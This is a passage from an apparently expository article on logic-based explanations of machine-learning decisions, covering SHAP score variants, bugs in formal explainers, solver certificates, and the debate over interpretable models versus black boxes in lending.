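Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's score under the stricter version is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Computing the scores is therefore at least as hard as deciding which features are relevant. It is NP-hard even for certain logic circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time.

The stricter scores also lose information. If adding a feature to a set raises precision from 50% to 99%, that increase adds nothing to the feature's score, because the set is still not sufficient. If a decision has only one abductive explanation, with 36 features, each of them scores 1/36, which doesn't help in choosing which ones to show an applicant. The scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a fact counted against the decision.

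The milder version is easy to add to the existing SHAP software. Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. The original software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the modified software never did. But the trees came from an earlier paper on SHAP's failures, and all had more than two possible outputs. When a yes/no model approves an application, the new payout is the same as the old one, so the applicant's lack of collateral would still get a score of −0.03.

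### Scores computed from samples

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) presents nuSHAP, which estimates the stricter scores by drawing random orders of the features and counting how often each feature completes a sufficient set. It draws enough orders to keep the error below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. The experiments used a limit of 0.0015 and a probability of 98.5%, which by ordinary sampling statistics can take about 650,000 orders. Even at a tenth of a second per order, a solver would need about 18 hours for one decision.

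nuSHAP therefore checks sufficiency against a sample of inputs instead of the whole model. It treats a set of features as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the instance on those features gets the same decision. The check is fast and works for any model, but Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting explanations are accurate about the data and not necessarily about the model.

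A sampled input that matches a set of features but gets a different decision from the model proves that the set is not sufficient. If the sample contains no such counterexample, there may still be one outside it. Explanations from samples therefore tend to be too short, and they can also name the wrong features. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone from one postcode and approves everyone else. If everyone in the sample from that postcode rents, and nobody else in the sample does, renting looks sufficient for refusal. The lender could then tell an applicant that it refuses people who rent, although the model would approve a renter from any other postcode.

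The same example shows a limit to the claim by Marques-Silva and colleagues that nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead. The tool always gives a score of 0 to any feature that is irrelevant in the sample. Renting is relevant in the sample but irrelevant to the model, so it would get a positive score. The guarantee extends to the model only if the sample includes every possible input or a solver does the checking. Létoffé and colleagues suggest using a solver for models whose explanations can be computed in polynomial time, such as decision trees.

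The 2025 paper compares nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using the inputs that SHAP had sampled. It covers 50 decisions per dataset, or 20 for the MNIST digits, and measures how closely the two methods' top five features agree, with most weight on the first few. The table shows some of the results, with SHAP's features ranked by absolute score.

| Dataset | Features | Inputs in the sample | Average overlap |
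|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 955 | 0.84 |
| mux6 | 6 | 64 | 0.69 |
| corral | 6 | 64 | 0.50 |
| spambase | 57 | 13,654 | 0.42 |
| adult | 14 | 68,046 | 0.31 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 2,961 | 0.08 |
| MNIST | 784 | 2,930 | 0.00 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues see "essentially no correlation" in these results, which is hard to reconcile with the first two rows. Some of the rankings probably agreed completely, although Marques-Silva and colleagues are surprised that the overlap is never 1. If the measure ignores everything after fifth place, two identical lists score only $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 0.97, which is the highest overlap reported.

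SHAP may have estimated its own scores well despite the low overlaps, because the comparison is with a different score. On mux6 and corral, the sample contained nearly all 64 possible inputs, so nuSHAP's sufficiency checks were almost exact, and the disagreement comes mainly from the difference between the two scores' definitions. On MNIST, nuSHAP's ranking is also doubtful. Its scores add up to 1, so the average over 784 pixels is 0.0013, which is less than the permitted error. The sample also has only 2,930 images, so a few pixels could look sufficient just because no other image in it matches them.

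### Exact SHAP scores for neural networks

Users who accept SHAP's definition still need to know whether the software's estimates are accurate. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for neural networks with an algorithm called VeriSHAP. The algorithm applies bound propagation, which VeriX+ also uses, to groups of feature sets at once.

For example, in the regression tree, revealing feature 1 changes the average by between −5/16 and 1/4, depending on which other features are already known, so its SHAP score must lie in that range. Splitting the cases by whether feature 3 is known narrows the range. Each half has a total weight of 1/2. If feature 3 is known, the change is always 1/4, so that half needs no further splitting. If it isn't, the change is between −5/16 and −1/8. Averaging the two halves puts the score between −1/32 and 1/16. Splitting the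 second half by whether feature 2 is known gives the exact score, 0.

VeriSHAP keeps splitting until the limits meet or are close enough. It saves time when many feature sets have the same effect, because it can handle them together. On an MNIST digit divided into an 8-by-8 grid of blocks, it found the exact scores in 34 seconds, although there are $2^{64}$ possible sets of blocks.

Boetius and colleagues also tested it on networks trained on tabular data. The usual exact method, which goes through every set, was faster for up to about a million sets but ran out of memory beyond that. The table gives median times for ten test cases per dataset. "Within 10%" means that each score is known to within ±10% of the network's output.

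| Dataset | Usual exact method | VeriSHAP: within 10% | VeriSHAP: exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German (credit) | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | out of memory | 17 s | 25 s |
| Default (credit) | out of memory | 127 s | 133 s |
| Sonar | out of memory | 13 s | not finished |

The largest problem that VeriSHAP solved exactly had 25 features and took 316 seconds. VeriSHAP could not produce tight bounds for three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, so the number of features alone does not determine the difficulty. The network's activation function also matters. On the Mushroom dataset, VeriSHAP took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for one that used tanh, a curved function, instead.

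The looser limits of 10% in either direction could pick out one or two dominant features in the Sonar data but could not rank the rest. The data have 60 features, and if these shared the output equally, each would account for less than 2% of it. The exact scores are also exact only for the background dataset used, here 100 records, and a different 100 would give different scores.

Sampling is still much faster for a single estimate, but it does not show how far off that estimate might be. A user can gauge the error by repeating the run and seeing how much the results vary. For KernelSHAP, the best-known estimator, 100 runs at the largest sample size that fitted in memory took 346 seconds on the Mushroom data, and the estimates were still less accurate than VeriSHAP's. Exact scores also let researchers compare estimators on larger problems than before. In these tests, LeverageSHAP, a newer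 method, was more accurate than KernelSHAP, while another, TreeMSR, did well on some datasets and badly on others.

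## Checking the explanation software itself

Researchers who compare SHAP and Anchors with exact answers assume that the software computing those answers is correct. Marques-Silva notes in his 2026 overview that the guarantees of logical explanations matter only if someone can check the explainers for bugs.

A mistake can enter at three points. The encoding may differ from the model that the lender runs, the solver may give a wrong answer, or the explainer's code may run the wrong queries or misreport the results.

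### Encodings that differ from the deployed model

Programs handle ties between trees in different ways. Izza and colleagues give an example of a three-tree forest that sorts iris flowers into three species. For a flower with sepals 5.0 cm long and 3.0 cm wide and petals 4.5 cm long and 1.8 cm wide, each tree votes for a different species. A program that gives ties to the first species on the list returns setosa. *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks (Technical Report)* (2022) defines forests that return no class in a tie. Scikit-learn uses the trees' probabilities and returns versicolor, which has the highest total at 1.05, compared with 1.00 for setosa and 0.95 for virginica.

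If the explainer and the model gave different answers for this flower, the mistake would be easy to catch. A mistake is harder to notice when they give the same answer for the case being explained. Suppose a lender's forest has two trees. One votes to approve anyone with an income, the other votes to approve anyone with a good history, and the lender's software refuses the applicant in a tie. An applicant with both is approved, and the correct explanation is {income, history}. If the explainer's encoding approves ties, the explainer returns {income}, although the lender refuses people who have an income but a poor history. If instead the software approved ties and the encoding refused them, the explanation would be too long.

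A wrong constant can have the same effect. XGBoost adds a starting value, the base score, to the outputs of its trees. For a yes/no decision, it first converts the base score $b$ to $\ln(b/(1-b))$, which is zero when $b$ is 0.5. According to the *Release Notes* of PyXAI, a library for explaining tree models, XGBoost changed how it stores the base score after version 1.7.3. PyXAI then produced wrong predictions and explanations until its developers corrected the code. Another package for explaining tree models, glex from the PlantedML group, hard-coded the base score as 0.5, while newer versions of XGBoost estimate it automatically.

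In the earlier boosted-tree example, age and a permanent job guaranteed a score of at least 0.5, which was enough for the positive class. That calculation assumed a constant of zero. If the deployed model has a base score of 0.3, the constant is about −0.85 and the lowest score is −0.35. The 35-year-old in the example still gets the positive class, with a score of 1.65, but someone with the same age and job and a higher income does not. The explanation is therefore false, even though the prediction for the 35-year-old is right.

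Rounding can also make an encoding behave differently from its model. XGBoost compares numbers in a 32-bit format that keeps about seven significant digits, and glex's developers had to change their own comparisons to match. In Izza and colleagues' boosted-tree model of iris flowers, two trees test whether the petals are shorter than 2.45 cm. The nearest 32-bit number to 2.45 is about 2.45000005. XGBoost rounds both the threshold and a petal length of 2.45 to this number, so a flower with 2.45 cm petals fails the test. The same flower would pass in a program that rounds the threshold but keeps the petal length at higher precision. If its sepals are 3.5 cm wide, XGBoost classifies it as versicolor and the other program classifies it as setosa. The iris data record lengths to one decimal place, so no test on those records would reveal the difference.

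### The PyXAI study

PyXAI handles decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues say that the software generates explanations from the model itself, which ensures that they are faithful. Huang, Izza and colleagues, who develop competing explainers, tested this claim in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* in November 2025. For each set of abductive explanations, they measured the share that was not sufficient for the decision and the share that was sufficient but contained unnecessary features. They made the same two measurements for contrastive explanations and reported faults for both random forests and boosted trees.

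PyXAI's developers admitted one bug in their reply, *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. When a random forest's trees split evenly between yes and no, PyXAI did not apply its tie-break rule properly, so some of its explanations were wrong. The developers fixed the rule and said that such cases did not look frequent in the study's results and would probably be rarer in forests with more trees.

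They attributed the other discrepancies, which they called numerous, to a difference in definitions. The study treats an explanation as a set of features fixed at the instance's own values. PyXAI instead looks for a minimal set of the conditions that the trees test. The developers' example is a model that decides whether a patient may have a medication. It says yes to anyone over 5 who is either no older than 30 or has not had a certain vaccine. For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, the only abductive explanation in the study's sense is {age}, because the model says yes to every 25-year-old. PyXAI finds two explanations:

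- The patient is over 5 and no older than 30.
- The patient is over 5 and unvaccinated.

The second explanation is not minimal by the study's standard, since age alone would be enough. The developers argue that it is still useful. A doctor who knows that children should not have the medication would see from "over 5" that the model's rule is wrong, whereas "the patient is 25" would not raise suspicion. Their case is stronger for contrastive explanations. The explanation {age} is correct under the study's definition, but a patient of 26 would get the same decision. PyXAI's conditions show that, for the decision to change, the age would have to fall to 5 or below, or rise above 30 in a patient who also has the vaccine.

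This defence applies to the complaints about minimality, but not to explanations that are insufficient. Anyone who shares a patient's exact age also satisfies "over 5 and no older than 30". So if an input matches the exact values but gets a different decision, it is a counterexample to the looser conditions too.

The developers gave a separate answer for two false contrastive explanations, one from a random forest and one from a boosted tree. PyXAI represents "over 5" and "over 30" as separate yes/no conditions, and it relies on a set of constraints, the domain theory, to rule out a patient who is over 30 but not over 5. If such impossible patients are allowed, an abductive explanation can be longer than it should be, and a contrastive explanation can be false because it may describe a change no real patient could undergo. The developers say that with the domain theory switched on, PyXAI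 returns neither false explanation and, in the random forest example, correctly names feature 7 instead of feature 1. That identifies the cause, but a user who leaves the domain theory out could still be misled in the same way.

### Certificates for a solver's answers

Solvers are complicated programs too. Their developers look for bugs by fuzzing, which means running them on many random problems to find inconsistent answers. Users do not have to rely on this, because they can check each answer separately.

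If the solver finds a counterexample, the user can run the model on it and see whether the decision changes. If the solver reports that there is no counterexample, there is nothing to run, and the user needs a proof. Suppose a lender wants to show that income alone guarantees approval under some model. After fixing income and requiring a refusal, the constraints on good history ($h$) and collateral ($c$) come down to four clauses:

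$$(h \vee c) \quad (h \vee \neg c) \quad (\neg h \vee c) \quad (\neg h \vee \neg c)$$

The solver's proof can be two lines long. The first line is the new clause $h$. To check it, a program assumes $h$ is false. The first clause then forces $c$ to be true and the second forces it to be false, which is a contradiction, so $h$ must be true. The second line is the empty clause, which means there is no solution. It follows because, with $h$ true, the third clause forces $c$ to be true and the fourth forces it to be false.

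The checker only follows forced consequences and never searches, so it can be a much simpler program than the solver. Researchers have proved some checkers correct by machine. A solver's proof may be exponentially long in the worst case, but Iser points out that its length tends to grow with the time the solver took. In practice, a computer can check the proofs that solvers manage to produce.

Certifying an abductive explanation takes one such proof, to show that the set of features is sufficient, and a counterexample for each feature, to show that the others are not enough without it. For {income, history} under the original loan rule, the counterexamples could be an applicant with a good history but no income, and one with an income but neither a good history nor collateral. The explanation with 36 sonar readings would need one proof and 36 counterexamples. A contrastive explanation needs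 one counterexample and a proof for each feature. For {history, collateral}, these are an altered applicant whom the model refuses, and two proofs that changing either feature alone would not lead to a refusal.

Certificates are easiest to obtain from SAT solvers. MILP solvers usually calculate with rounded numbers and allow tiny violations of the constraints, so a finding that no counterexample exists is less reliable when two classes have nearly equal scores. Even a correct proof about a neural network's equations may not hold for the deployed network, which rounds after each calculation.

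### Explainers with a machine-checked proof

A proof that the explainer's code is correct covers every answer it gives, whereas a certificate covers only one. Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, produced such a proof for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the result. They used the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language.

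Monotonic classifiers are a convenient starting point because testing a set of features takes two runs of the model and no solver, as in the earlier example of a student's marks. Hurault and Marques-Silva proved that algorithms based on this test always return correct explanations, and that they also work for stable classifiers, a larger family of models. They then extracted a program from the proofs. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is stable.

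Experiments showed that the certified explainer scales, and certification probably slows it only slightly. In tests reported in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021), running the classifier took 99.99% of an uncertified explainer's total time for a model of cars' fuel consumption and 99.54% for a tree ensemble. If a certified program ran the classifier equally often but took ten times as long over its own steps, the total time would rise by only about 0.1% for the fuel consumption model and 4% for the tree ensemble.

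Progress beyond these models has been slow. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) moved from producing single explanations to listing multiple ones, but again for monotonic classifiers. rozlynd's *Formally Certified Random Forest Explainer* is an open-source program for random forests, also proved correct in Coq. Its developer calls it a work in progress, and for now it runs on a forest written into its source code. A lender with a random forest will therefore have to check individual explanations instead of relying on a certified explainer.

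### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer who has the deployed model, the encoding and a proposed abductive explanation can carry out four checks.

1. **Compare the model with the encoding.** Run raw applications through the deployed system, including any preprocessing, and fix the same inputs in the encoding. The solver should find a solution with the model's decision and no solution with any other decision. Both halves matter. An encoding that contradicts itself has no solutions at all, so it would pass the second half, and a solver could then "prove" any explanation correct. Random inputs can miss a rare difference. If the model and the encoding disagree on one input in 10,000, then 10,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing it.

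2. **Attack the explanation with samples.** Keep the explanation's features fixed, vary the others and run the deployed model. A single different decision refutes the explanation, unless the input breaks a background constraint that the explanation openly assumes. This check bypasses the encoding, the solver and the explainer, so it can expose a fault in any of them. It can still miss rare exceptions. If one matching input in a thousand gets a different decision, 3,000 samples have a 5% chance of missing them all. The check also cannot detect unnecessary features.

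3. **Repeat the deletion steps.** Use a different solver, and run every counterexample through the deployed model. A confirmed counterexample shows that the explanation needs the feature. A feature that the explainer kept only because its solver ran out of time may turn out to be unnecessary. A second solver will repeat any mistake in the encoding, however. In the two-tree forest, it would agree that history can be dropped.

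4. **Check the proof.** Run a verified checker on the solver's proof that the explanation is sufficient. The reviewer should also confirm that the constraints in the proof are the encoding from the first check, the features in the explanation and a different decision, with nothing else added. If the explainer fixed an extra feature by mistake, the proof could be valid but would support a longer explanation than the one reported. This check catches solver errors but not encoding errors. For the two-tree forest, a solver could supply a valid proof that income alone guarantees approval.

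An encoding error that affects only rare inputs can pass all four checks. In a forest of 100 trees, for example, random samples may never produce a tie. The reviewer can add a constraint that exactly 50 trees vote each way, use the solver to look for inputs that satisfy it, and run any it finds through the deployed model. The same method works for scores close to a cutoff and for values exactly on a threshold. It finds only the kinds of error the reviewer thought to look for, and ruling out the rest would require a proof that the encoding matches the deployed code.

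## Choosing a model and weighing explanation against accuracy

A lender can explain the decisions of a model it already uses without changing them, so the model's accuracy stays the same, but the explanations may be long and take time to compute. A lender that hasn't chosen a model yet can also pick or train one that is easy to explain. This can make explanations shorter and quicker to compute, but the model may make more mistakes. Only the choice of model puts accuracy at risk, though people often speak of a single trade-off between accuracy and explanation.

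### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In the 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that a person can read as a whole, such as a small decision tree or a short list of rules. The article's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its workings are secret, and it can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a rule list that is about as accurate. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

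Rudin also argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the model on every input would be the model itself. This is a good argument against tools that approximate a model, but it doesn't apply to abductive explanations. If {history, collateral} is the abductive explanation for a refused applicant, the model refuses every applicant with the same history and collateral, and the explanation doesn't cover anyone else.

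Rudin's other arguments still apply to exact explanations. Explaining one refusal does not reveal the whole model, so a rule like the one about asthma and pneumonia could go unnoticed until someone thought to look for it. Rudin also expects interpretable models to lose little accuracy when the features are meaningful, as they are in a loan application. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple.

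### Unneeded conditions in decision trees

Researchers who work on logical explanations object that interpretable models need explaining too. The usual explanation of a tree's decision is the path the case follows from the top of the tree to a leaf. In the loan tree from the discussion of encodings, three of the five paths contain conditions that the decision does not need.

| Path | Decision | Unneeded conditions | Possible applicants |
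|---|---|---|---|
| no income | refuse | none | 8 |
| income, good history | approve | none | 4 |
| income, poor history, no collateral | refuse | income | 2 |
| income, poor history, collateral, high debt | refuse | income, collateral | 1 |
| income, poor history, collateral, low debt | approve | poor history | 1 |

An applicant on the last path would read that the lender approved the loan partly because of a poor credit history. The abductive explanation, {income, collateral, low debt}, leaves out credit history. The tree has no superfluous tests. The extra condition appears only because the tree has to test credit history before it reaches collateral.

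Published trees have the same fault. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) gives the example of a textbook decision tree that predicts whether someone will read an online post. One path predicts "reads" for a short post by a known author in a follow-up thread. The follow-up condition is redundant, because the tree also predicts "reads" for every short post in a new thread.

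Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) write that unneeded conditions are "often observed in more than 80% of the paths" of learned trees, citing experiments in *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020). That paper tested two tree-learning programs on many public datasets and found unneeded conditions in an average of 32.1% of paths for one program and 46.9% for the other, so the 80% figure describes the worse datasets and not a typical tree.

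The share of paths with unneeded conditions can also differ from the share of applicants who follow them. In the loan tree, 60% of the paths have unneeded conditions, but only four of the 16 possible applicants follow them. The share of inputs can instead be the larger one, since Izza and colleagues found trees in which such paths cover up to 98% of all possible inputs.

The number of unneeded conditions has no general limit. If a model outputs yes when any of ten conditions holds, a tree can test them one after another. The longest path to a yes then lists nine failed conditions and one that holds, although the last one is enough. In a tree only three levels deep, no path has more than three conditions, so at most two can be unneeded. The objection is therefore much stronger against deep trees than against the small ones that Rudin recommends.

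Removing the extra conditions also takes little computation. The deletion algorithm needs no solver for a tree, and Izza and colleagues describe the running times in their experiments as negligible. A lender that uses a decision tree should send applicants the abductive explanation instead of the path.

### The answer from Rudin's group

Rudin and colleagues accept the point about paths. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner et al., 2025), they write that "decision trees can be misleading" because a tree represents a particular order of tests as well as a decision rule. For example, two trees that predict yes exactly when two conditions both hold can test those conditions in opposite orders, although their predictions always agree.

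Their remedy is to replace the tree with the shortest equivalent logical formula. For the loan tree, the result is five lines:

- approve: income and good history
- approve: income, collateral and low debt
- refuse: no income
- refuse: poor history and no collateral
- refuse: poor history and high debt

These lines describe the whole model, and each is also an abductive explanation for every applicant who matches it. In general, the shortest formula can leave out some explanations, because a few lines may be enough to cover every case. McTavish and colleagues therefore offer a longer form that includes every explanation. A lender would need the longer form to show that age is irrelevant to a decision.

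The formula is useful when information is missing. Suppose an applicant has an income, collateral and low debt, but the bank cannot find a credit history. The bank cannot complete the tree's second test, but it can approve the applicant using the second line of the formula. When the researchers deleted half of all values at random from four datasets, 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases could be decided with the formula as by following the paths.

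The group also counted how many good trees a developer can choose from. The table covers trees of at most three levels whose training score, which combines errors with a penalty for each leaf, is within 0.02 of the best. The last column counts trees that always make the same predictions as a single tree.

| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Different decision rules |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 12,785 | 2,135 |
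| Coupon (accepting an offer) | 666 | 55 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 4,657 |

This supports Rudin's view that many models fit such data about equally well. A lender with a thousand rules to choose from could probably find one that doesn't use the postcode. The counts compare trees only with other trees, though, so they don't show how close a tree comes to the most accurate model of any kind.

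Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, replied that finding the shortest formula is needlessly hard. They built trees that trigger the method's worst-case behavior. The method took 46 minutes on a tree with 39 nodes, and they stopped it after more than 40 hours on one with 45. Their algorithms work directly on the tree in polynomial time. For example, to test whether two trees always agree, they compare every path in one tree with every path in the other that leads to a different decision, and look for an input that fits both. For a tree with 6,003 nodes, this test took under eight minutes, and computing one abductive explanation took under four.

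They also point out that a rule can have two shortest formulas. If the software does not always pick the same one, it could report that two equivalent trees differ. McTavish and colleagues guard against this by requiring the software to choose in a fixed order, which Marques-Silva and Ignatiev consider hard to guarantee in practice.

The reply is right about efficiency, and the direct algorithms are the better choice for explaining a large tree's decisions. Efficiency matters less for the trees that Rudin's group has in mind. A tree with three levels of yes/no tests has at most 15 nodes, and the group acknowledges that its method relies on trees having few leaves. Unlike single explanations, the formula also shows the reader the entire model, without unneeded conditions.

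### Whether the proposal is discredited

In the 2026 talk *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva says that proposals to use interpretable models instead of complex ones "have also been largely discredited", and cites four papers. Marques-Silva co-wrote three of them: the two studies of redundant paths and *No silver bullet* (2023), whose subtitle is "interpretable ML models must be explained". The fourth is the paper from Rudin's group, which recommends still using trees, but in a better form.

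That word is too strong for the evidence. The evidence shows that a path through a decision tree is often a poor explanation, and Rudin's group now agrees, but it does not show that black boxes are more accurate or that people cannot read a small tree and spot a bad rule in it. The logicians' own results also give a lender a reason to prefer trees, because trees are among the models for which logical explanations are easiest to compute.

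Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "interpretable". Izza and colleagues measure it by how briefly a model's own output explains one prediction, and by that standard a tree with long paths does badly. Rudin means that a person can follow the whole model. Marques-Silva complains in the 2024 survey that interpretability is subjective and has no accepted definition. That criticism is fair, but the concept can still be useful. The claims that interpretable models need explaining and that people should often use them both still hold.

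### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

Some of the accuracy loss blamed on decision trees comes from how the trees are built. Common programs such as CART build a tree greedily from the top, choosing the best test at each step and never revising it. Bertsimas and Dunn (2017), in *Optimal Classification Trees*, searched for the best complete tree instead. Their trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than CART's on average across 53 public datasets, and just as easy to read.

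On some data, a complex model is no more accurate than a simple one. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly for about 65% of defendants in one Florida county, while a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was correct for about 67%. Outcomes like these depend heavily on chance and on events after the prediction, which limits how accurate any model can be. McTavish and colleagues cite research showing that simpler trees tend to perform competitively when outcomes are noisy in this way.

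The pneumonia study by Caruana and colleagues also found little or no loss of accuracy from using a readable model. They measured how well each model ranked patients by risk, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Their readable model, which adds up separate effects for single features and pairs of features, scored 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for boosted trees.

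In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) looked for a trade-off between accuracy and explainability in public policy data. They measured explainability by how well people understood each model, including whether they could predict its output. They found no direct trade-off, but participants did not understand the interpretable models better than the black boxes. This suggests that choosing an interpretable model such as a decision tree does not necessarily reduce accuracy or improve understanding.

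Competing models have become stronger since then. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets in *TabArena*, a benchmark for data in tables. Boosted trees remained among the strongest models, and neural networks caught up with them when given more computing time. Tabular foundation models did best on smaller datasets. These are large networks, trained in advance on many other tables, that take a new training set as part of their input. The Explainable Boosting Machine, the additive model in the comparison, ranked below the best boosted trees.

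The ranking is based on how often each model beats the others, so a model can rank high even if its error is only slightly lower. The benchmark also leaves out single decision trees. Still, it shows that developers who want the highest possible accuracy on a small dataset may now prefer the models that are hardest to explain. Encoding a tabular foundation model would require representing millions of weights as well as the training set, and solvers can only handle far smaller networks.

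### Additive models with proved explanations

An additive model computes a score by adding up a separate contribution from each feature. The lender's rule can take this form. Income is worth 3 points, a good history 2, collateral 1 and low debt 1, and the lender approves anyone with at least 5. The applicant with all four advantages has 7 points and could lose 2 and still be approved.

This makes a smallest explanation easy to find. The program first frees the features that could lose the fewest points. Collateral and low debt could lose 2 points together, so both can be free. Freeing history as well would raise the possible loss to 4, so the explanation is {income, history}. If the program had started with history, it would have used up the allowance at once and returned {income, collateral, low debt}. Sorting the features by their possible loss avoids this, and the same reasoning makes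 smallest explanations easy to find for naive Bayes classifiers.

In a neural additive model, a small neural network replaces each fixed number of points:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

Each network $f_i$ takes one feature and can represent an effect that rises and falls, such as a risk that is high for the young and the old. This makes it harder to find how far changing a feature could push the model away from its decision. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use a verifier to bound each network's worst output and tighten the bounds until they can rank the features. They then use binary search to find how many features can be left free.

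The table compares their method with the deletion algorithm, which starts by freeing the features it estimates to be least sensitive. Both methods guarantee the decision only for inputs within a stated distance of the case.

| Dataset | Additive method: features | Additive method: seconds | Deletion: features | Deletion: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 | 36 | 16.3 | 637 |
| Credit | 3.8 | 133 | 3.8 | 408 |
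| FICO HELOC (home loans) | 5.6 | 318 | 9.5 | 250 |

The explanations are the smallest possible, which is infeasible for most ordinary networks. Speed improves less consistently, as the home loan data show.

People usually interpret these models by plotting each feature's curve. Bassan and colleagues tested whether this is enough by replacing each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This cut the time to between 5 and 7 seconds, but only 31% of the resulting explanations for the credit data and 25% for the home loan data were sufficient. Evenly spaced points can miss a narrow dip in a curve, so explanations may need a proof even when people can plot the model.

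### Letting features interact

A purely additive model cannot represent some rules, such as a shop's rule that it accepts an order if the card and the delivery address are both domestic or both foreign. Neither fact counts for or against the order until the other is known. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) extend additive models with small networks that take two or more features at once. They report that the resulting models are much more accurate than standard neural additive models.

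They also prove that it rules out the easy method, because finding a smallest explanation can then be as hard as for an unrestricted neural network, even if each network takes only a small, fixed number of features. The difficulty comes from features that several networks share. Suppose two networks use the same feature, and one contributes −2 and the other +3 when it is "no", and the reverse when it is "yes". The total is always 1, but a program that considers the networks separately would have to allow for a total of −4.

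One option is to keep the pessimistic assumption that each network could receive a different value for the same feature. The explanation then always guarantees the decision, but it may contain more features than necessary. The other option is to allow only a few interactions, so that the features fall into small groups that do not overlap. The program can then treat each group as a single unit, and the explanations are again the smallest possible.

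The table compares models that include every pair of features, explained using the pessimistic method, to models that include only a few pairs. Explanation sizes are given as shares of all features, and the distance limit is 0.1.

| Dataset | Accuracy: all pairs | Accuracy: few pairs | Size: all pairs | Size: few pairs | Seconds: all pairs | Seconds: few pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 86.4% | 86.5% | 26% | 20% | 63 | 867 |
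| Bike Sharing | 92.3% | 91.6% | 34% | 24% | 61 | 243 |
| California Housing | 88.9% | 87.8% | 20% | 16% | 72 | 50 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 67.4% | 68.0% | 51% | 20% | 26 | 40 |
| German Credit | 72.5% | 72.5% | 65% | 31% | 137 | 216 |
| HELOC (home loans) | 72.5% | 74.1% | 38% | 21% | 910 | 710 |

Leaving out most of the pairs lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points and sometimes raised it. On the other three datasets in the study, accuracy did not change. Some of these datasets are small, and German Credit has only 1,000 records in total, so a one-point difference there means little. Even so, the pattern suggests that a developer should start with a few interactions and add more only if accuracy clearly improves.

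Larger groups of features can improve accuracy. On the bike data, accuracy rose from 91.6% with pairs to 93.0% with groups of up to four. The method explained every case with groups of up to three, but often had trouble finishing with groups of up to four.

The distance limit remains a drawback for lending. A developer can avoid it by using an additive model whose curves are flat steps, such as an Explainable Boosting Machine without interactions. The worst value of each feature is then its lowest step, and sorting the features gives a smallest explanation that holds for all inputs, without a verifier.

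### Training a network to be explained

For images and other data where trees and additive models do badly, developers can change how they train an ordinary network. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train a network to output a set of sufficient features along with each prediction. During training, they keep the features the network selects, alter the rest, and run the result through the network again. The network is penalised for changing its prediction and for selecting many features. They report accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training, and much faster explanations than those from tools that analyse a finished network.

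The training encourages the selected features to be sufficient but does not prove that they are. A verifier could check each set with one query, whereas deletion needs roughly one query per feature. If the set passes, deletion can start from it instead of from the whole image. A failed check uses only one query. The combination looks promising for small networks, but the check is still infeasible for large ones.

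The other option is robust training, which teaches a network to keep its decision when the input changes slightly. In the VeriX+ experiments, it shortened the explanations of decisions about handwritten digits and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The loss of accuracy is much larger on harder images. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, trained networks so that a verifier could prove them robust. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, their networks were right about 80% of the time when trained for brightness changes of up to 2/255, and about 54% of the time for changes of up to 8/255. Ordinary networks exceed 95%. A developer would rarely give up that much accuracy for shorter explanations alone, though it may be worthwhile where someone might tamper with the images. The training also helps only with explanations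 that have a distance limit, because it covers only small changes.

### Which model to choose

A lender can't choose a model from published comparisons alone, because the accuracy gap between models varies so much from one dataset to another. The lender should train a strong model, such as boosted trees, as a benchmark, then compare its accuracy with that of a small optimal tree and an additive model on the same test cases.

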